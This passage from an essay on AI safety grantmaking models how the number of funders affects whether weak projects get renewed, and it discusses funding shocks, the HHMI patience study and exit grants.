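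Another $600,000 would buy a 3 percent chance at $20 million, which has an expected value of about $615,000. The first grant was a good bet, but a renewal would barely break even. A funder that excused the failure because the project had always been a long shot would miss that the case for funding it had weakened.

General support can also help to end failing research, because people find it easier to admit that an idea hasn't worked when they know they will keep their jobs. This may have happened when MIRI gave up its main project in 2020.

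### How many poor projects would survive?

A simple model shows how much the result depends on the number of funders. Suppose 100 projects need renewal, of which 20 are good, meaning that another grant would be worthwhile, and 80 are poor. Reviewers can't tell for certain which are which, so they approve 70 percent of the good projects and 40 percent of the poor ones.

With one funder, the review renews 14 good projects and 32 poor ones. It stops 48 poor projects, but also 6 good ones. Most of the renewed projects are still poor because the review started with 80 poor projects and only 20 good ones.

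Now suppose there are three funders, each reviews every project independently, and any of them can keep a project going. A project ends only if all three reject it. If p is the chance that one funder passes it, the chance that it survives is:

1 − (1 − p)³

This is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 percent, for a good project and 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent, for a poor one.

But the funders may not decide independently. If the second and third always accept the first one's verdict, three funders are no better or worse than one. The table also includes a case in between, where the second and third accept the first one's verdict on half of the projects and judge the other half independently.

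| Arrangement | Good projects kept, of 20 | Poor projects kept, of 80 | Good projects as a share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One funder | 14 | 32 | 30% |
| Three funders, the others always follow the first | 14 | 32 | 30% |
| Three funders, the others follow half the time | 17 | 47 | 26% |
| Three independent funders | 19 | 63 | 24% |

Several independent funders together save nearly all of the good projects that a single funder would have stopped by mistake, but they also keep about twice as many poor projects going as a single funder would. Having several funders should therefore be the choice if the main worry is losing a rare success, though one funder might be preferable if it is wasting researchers' time.

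Repeated reviews widen the gap between having one funder and having three. If reviewers' mistakes in each round are independent of their earlier ones, a single funder would keep only 5 of the 80 poor projects and 7 of the 20 good ones after three rounds. Three independent funders would still be supporting 39 poor projects and 18 good ones. But a reviewer who liked a project the first time will probably like it again, so the number of funded projects would fall more slowly in both cases.

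### Which arrangement is closest to AI safety?

Whether renewal decisions stop failing research probably depends on the size of the project. The research organisation FAR.AI obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters. If one of them stopped funding it, FAR.AI might shrink but would probably continue.

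According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, the Long-Term Future Fund was sometimes the only funder that people doing technical safety work applied to. Open Philanthropy's grants in this area tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, so one refusal from the Long-Term Future Fund could end the work of a single researcher who needed $40,000.

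Some evidence suggests that funders defer to one another. In a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the former LTFF manager who criticised the fund's reliance on personal networks added that new organisations with large budgets took particularly long to evaluate. In those cases, the commenter said, managers were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's view of the person or organisation. Some of Manifund's regrantors similarly followed Evan Hubinger in funding Timaeus.

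But following another funder's approval makes no difference in the model, because a project needs only one approval to survive. Only following a refusal stops more projects, and refusals are much harder to follow because funders seldom announce them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient wrote that he was happy to see many of SFF's recent grantees get generous funding, but that in some cases he knew specific information that made him pessimistic. He wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same decisions. A commenter replied that sharing some of that information with SFF would be very useful.

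Telling other evaluators about Coefficient's doubts would probably stop some poor grants. It would also spread Coefficient's mistakes, since an evaluator who hears that the largest funder has doubts may not look much further. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a preference for projects that excite at least one evaluator. This makes it easier for a project to get funded when other evaluators have doubts, so one SFF round is a little like several independent funders.

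Newer arrangements may add donors without adding as many separate judgements. In Lightcone Commons, the platform distributing much of the LTFF's remaining money, evaluators rank the projects and each donor chooses which evaluators to defer to, and in what proportion. *Closing the LTFF* says the first round was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million. If most donors choose the same two evaluators, a project those two dislike has few other chances of funding. Coefficient Giving also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes.

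### Losing funding for other reasons

In the model so far, projects lose funding only because a reviewer thinks badly of them. Jaime Vazquez, who works on planning and evaluation at the Pew Charitable Trusts, lists other reasons foundations leave a field, including new strategies, smaller budgets, changes of leadership and political events. Most of these have happened in AI safety since 2022.

The collapse of FTX that November led the LTFF to raise its threshold and left it less able to judge applications well. Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the collapse brought the fund more applications, made each decision harder and raised the stakes, while at least one manager was overwhelmed by the aftermath.

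Good Ventures gave a different reason for its withdrawals in 2024. Its leaders had expanded into so many areas that they no longer had the time and energy to engage with each one. The areas it left made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and less than 10 percent of any one programme. Open Philanthropy's staff did not make the decision, and Good Ventures accepted that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities. In October 2025 it became willing to fund one of those areas again, research on whether AI systems could have moral status, but that was too late for any group that had already closed.

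Open Philanthropy's funding for technical AI research also fell. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted in late 2024, sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database by topic. Excluding grants for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do, technical funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Evaluations made up 68 percent of the technical grants in 2024, mostly because Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for benchmarks.

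These figures are rough because the analysis took a few hours, classified most grants by title alone, and relied on a database that lists grants months after the decision. It found $28 million of technical grants in 2024, while Coefficient has since put the year's total at $46 million. If the same share of the larger figure went to evaluations, other technical research got about $15 million, which is still less than a quarter of the 2022 amount.

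Peter Favaloro, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical grants, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held this work back too much for a year or two. He added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Open Philanthropy later also cited disappointment with its earlier technical grants, so past results played some part, but this was a judgement about the whole programme. Good and bad interpretability labs alike had to seek money from a funder with very few people to read their proposals.

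Suppose a shock like this ends 30 percent of projects at random, and one funder then reviews the rest. Without the shock, 60 percent of poor projects and 30 percent of good ones lost their funding, so a poor project was twice as likely to lose it. With the shock, 72 percent of poor projects and 51 percent of good ones lose their funding, so a poor project is only 1.4 times as likely to lose it. An outsider can therefore infer rather little about a group's research from the fact that it lost its grant in 2023 or 2024.

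The LTFF's closure is another example. *Closing the LTFF* attributes it to the managers' other opportunities and the legal complexity of the grants they most wanted to make. It doesn't say that the grantees had done badly.

### Renewals when money is plentiful

Coefficient Giving's technical spending has more than tripled since 2024, and its individual grants have become larger. It says that most of its grants of more than $20 million for global catastrophic risks, the programme area that includes AI and biosecurity, date from this year. Its staff also encourage existing grantees to consider how they could spend more. Redwood Research, for example, is getting over $70 million for the next two years.

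This should mean fewer good projects end because the money ran out. It also weakens one reason to end poor projects, that the money could do more elsewhere.

In the one-funder model, the review stops 54 projects, including 6 good ones. Suppose each renewal costs the same, a poor project produces nothing, and the funder can put the savings into new grants worth twice their cost. The savings are then worth 108 renewals, so renewing everything would be better only if each good project returned more than 18 times its cost (108 ÷ 6). But if the funder lacks the staff to find new projects, and the savings are worth only half as much as the renewals cost, the required return drops to 4.5 times. Many hits-based funders hope for more than that, so renewing everything could be rational for them.

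The calculation leaves out the researchers' time. If each of the 48 poor projects employs four people, stopping them would free 192 people for better work. Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A funder that renews weak grants because it has plenty of money may therefore be wasting researchers' time, which is much scarcer.

Renewals can still direct money toward stronger groups without ending any research. Muehlhauser says in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient's renewals focus especially on expanding the best performers. If a strong group's budget grows from $1 million to $4 million while a weak group's stays at $1 million, the weak group's share of their combined funding falls from a half to a fifth. That is an improvement, but everyone in the weak group is still doing the same research.

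Coefficient's shorter investigations should leave fewer strong groups waiting for a renewal. They are probably enough to identify an outstanding organisation, but they give Coefficient less time to find out that one of that organisation's projects has stalled. Coefficient still expects to reject many proposals, including good ones, to leave room for its most important bets.

### Patience with early failure

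Stopping research at the first disappointment could also make scientists too cautious. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studies this by comparing two ways of funding US biomedical research.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appoints scientists for five years and typically renews them at least once. It chooses people rather than projects, gives them detailed feedback and lets them move to a new idea when the first one fails. A standard NIH grant typically lasted about three years, paid for a defined project and was hard to renew after a failure.

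The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI picks people who are already very successful, the study compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH funding, rather than with average NIH grantees. It gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI scientists before HHMI appointed them. It then compared how much each group's output changed. For example, if HHMI scientists went from four papers a year to seven and the others went from four to five, the estimated effect of the appointment would be two extra papers a year.

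Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output by 39 percent and their number of papers among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI scientists were also about 35 percent more likely to publish papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. They changed topics more, which suggests that they were trying new things.

This result is attractive to a hits-based funder, which can accept more flops in exchange for twice as many major successes. It is also some of the best evidence available on the question, because it compares similar scientists under different rules. But HHMI also provided more money, prestige and contact with other leading scientists, and the study can't separate their effects from that of patience. HHMI may also have noticed promise that didn't show up in publication records.

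The scientists were also exceptionally good and had years of results behind them, so patience may help less with a newcomer on a first grant. AI safety funders may have less time to wait for results. Coefficient has a team planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, which could be before a five-year appointment ends.

A funder can combine HHMI's approach with a kill criterion if the criterion applies to the method and not the people. The four-person lab could drop its detector after a failed test and spend the rest of its grant on another idea. The funder would still be patient with the researchers, without paying for a third and fourth year of the same idea.

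### Exit grants

When a funder decides to stop funding an organisation, it can make an exit grant to give the organisation time to adjust. HHMI similarly gave reduced support for two more years to scientists it did not renew.

Open Philanthropy's *Charity Science Health* describes an exit grant of $214,425 to a global health charity. GiveWell, which had recommended the charity's earlier grants, decided in May 2019 to stop supporting it. The exit grant followed that December and covered operating costs until May 2020, so the charity had about a year after the decision to find other funders.

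An exit grant doesn't necessarily mean the work was poor. Open Philanthropy gave Future of Research, a group that tries to improve how science works, a $150,000 exit grant after paying less attention to science policy than it had planned. It said it was not in a position to evaluate the group's work properly. The previous grant was $300,000 over two years, so the exit grant was worth one more year at the same rate and would look like a renewal in a list of amounts and dates.

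Exit grants cost money that could go to better projects, but they probably make it easier for a funder to decline a renewal, because doing so doesn't put people out of work the following month. They could also make researchers more honest if the funder promised the money in advance. The lab's grant comes to $25,000 a month, so guaranteeing four months' funding after a failed test would cost up to $100,000. The lab's staff would then have less reason to choose an easy test or explain away a bad result.
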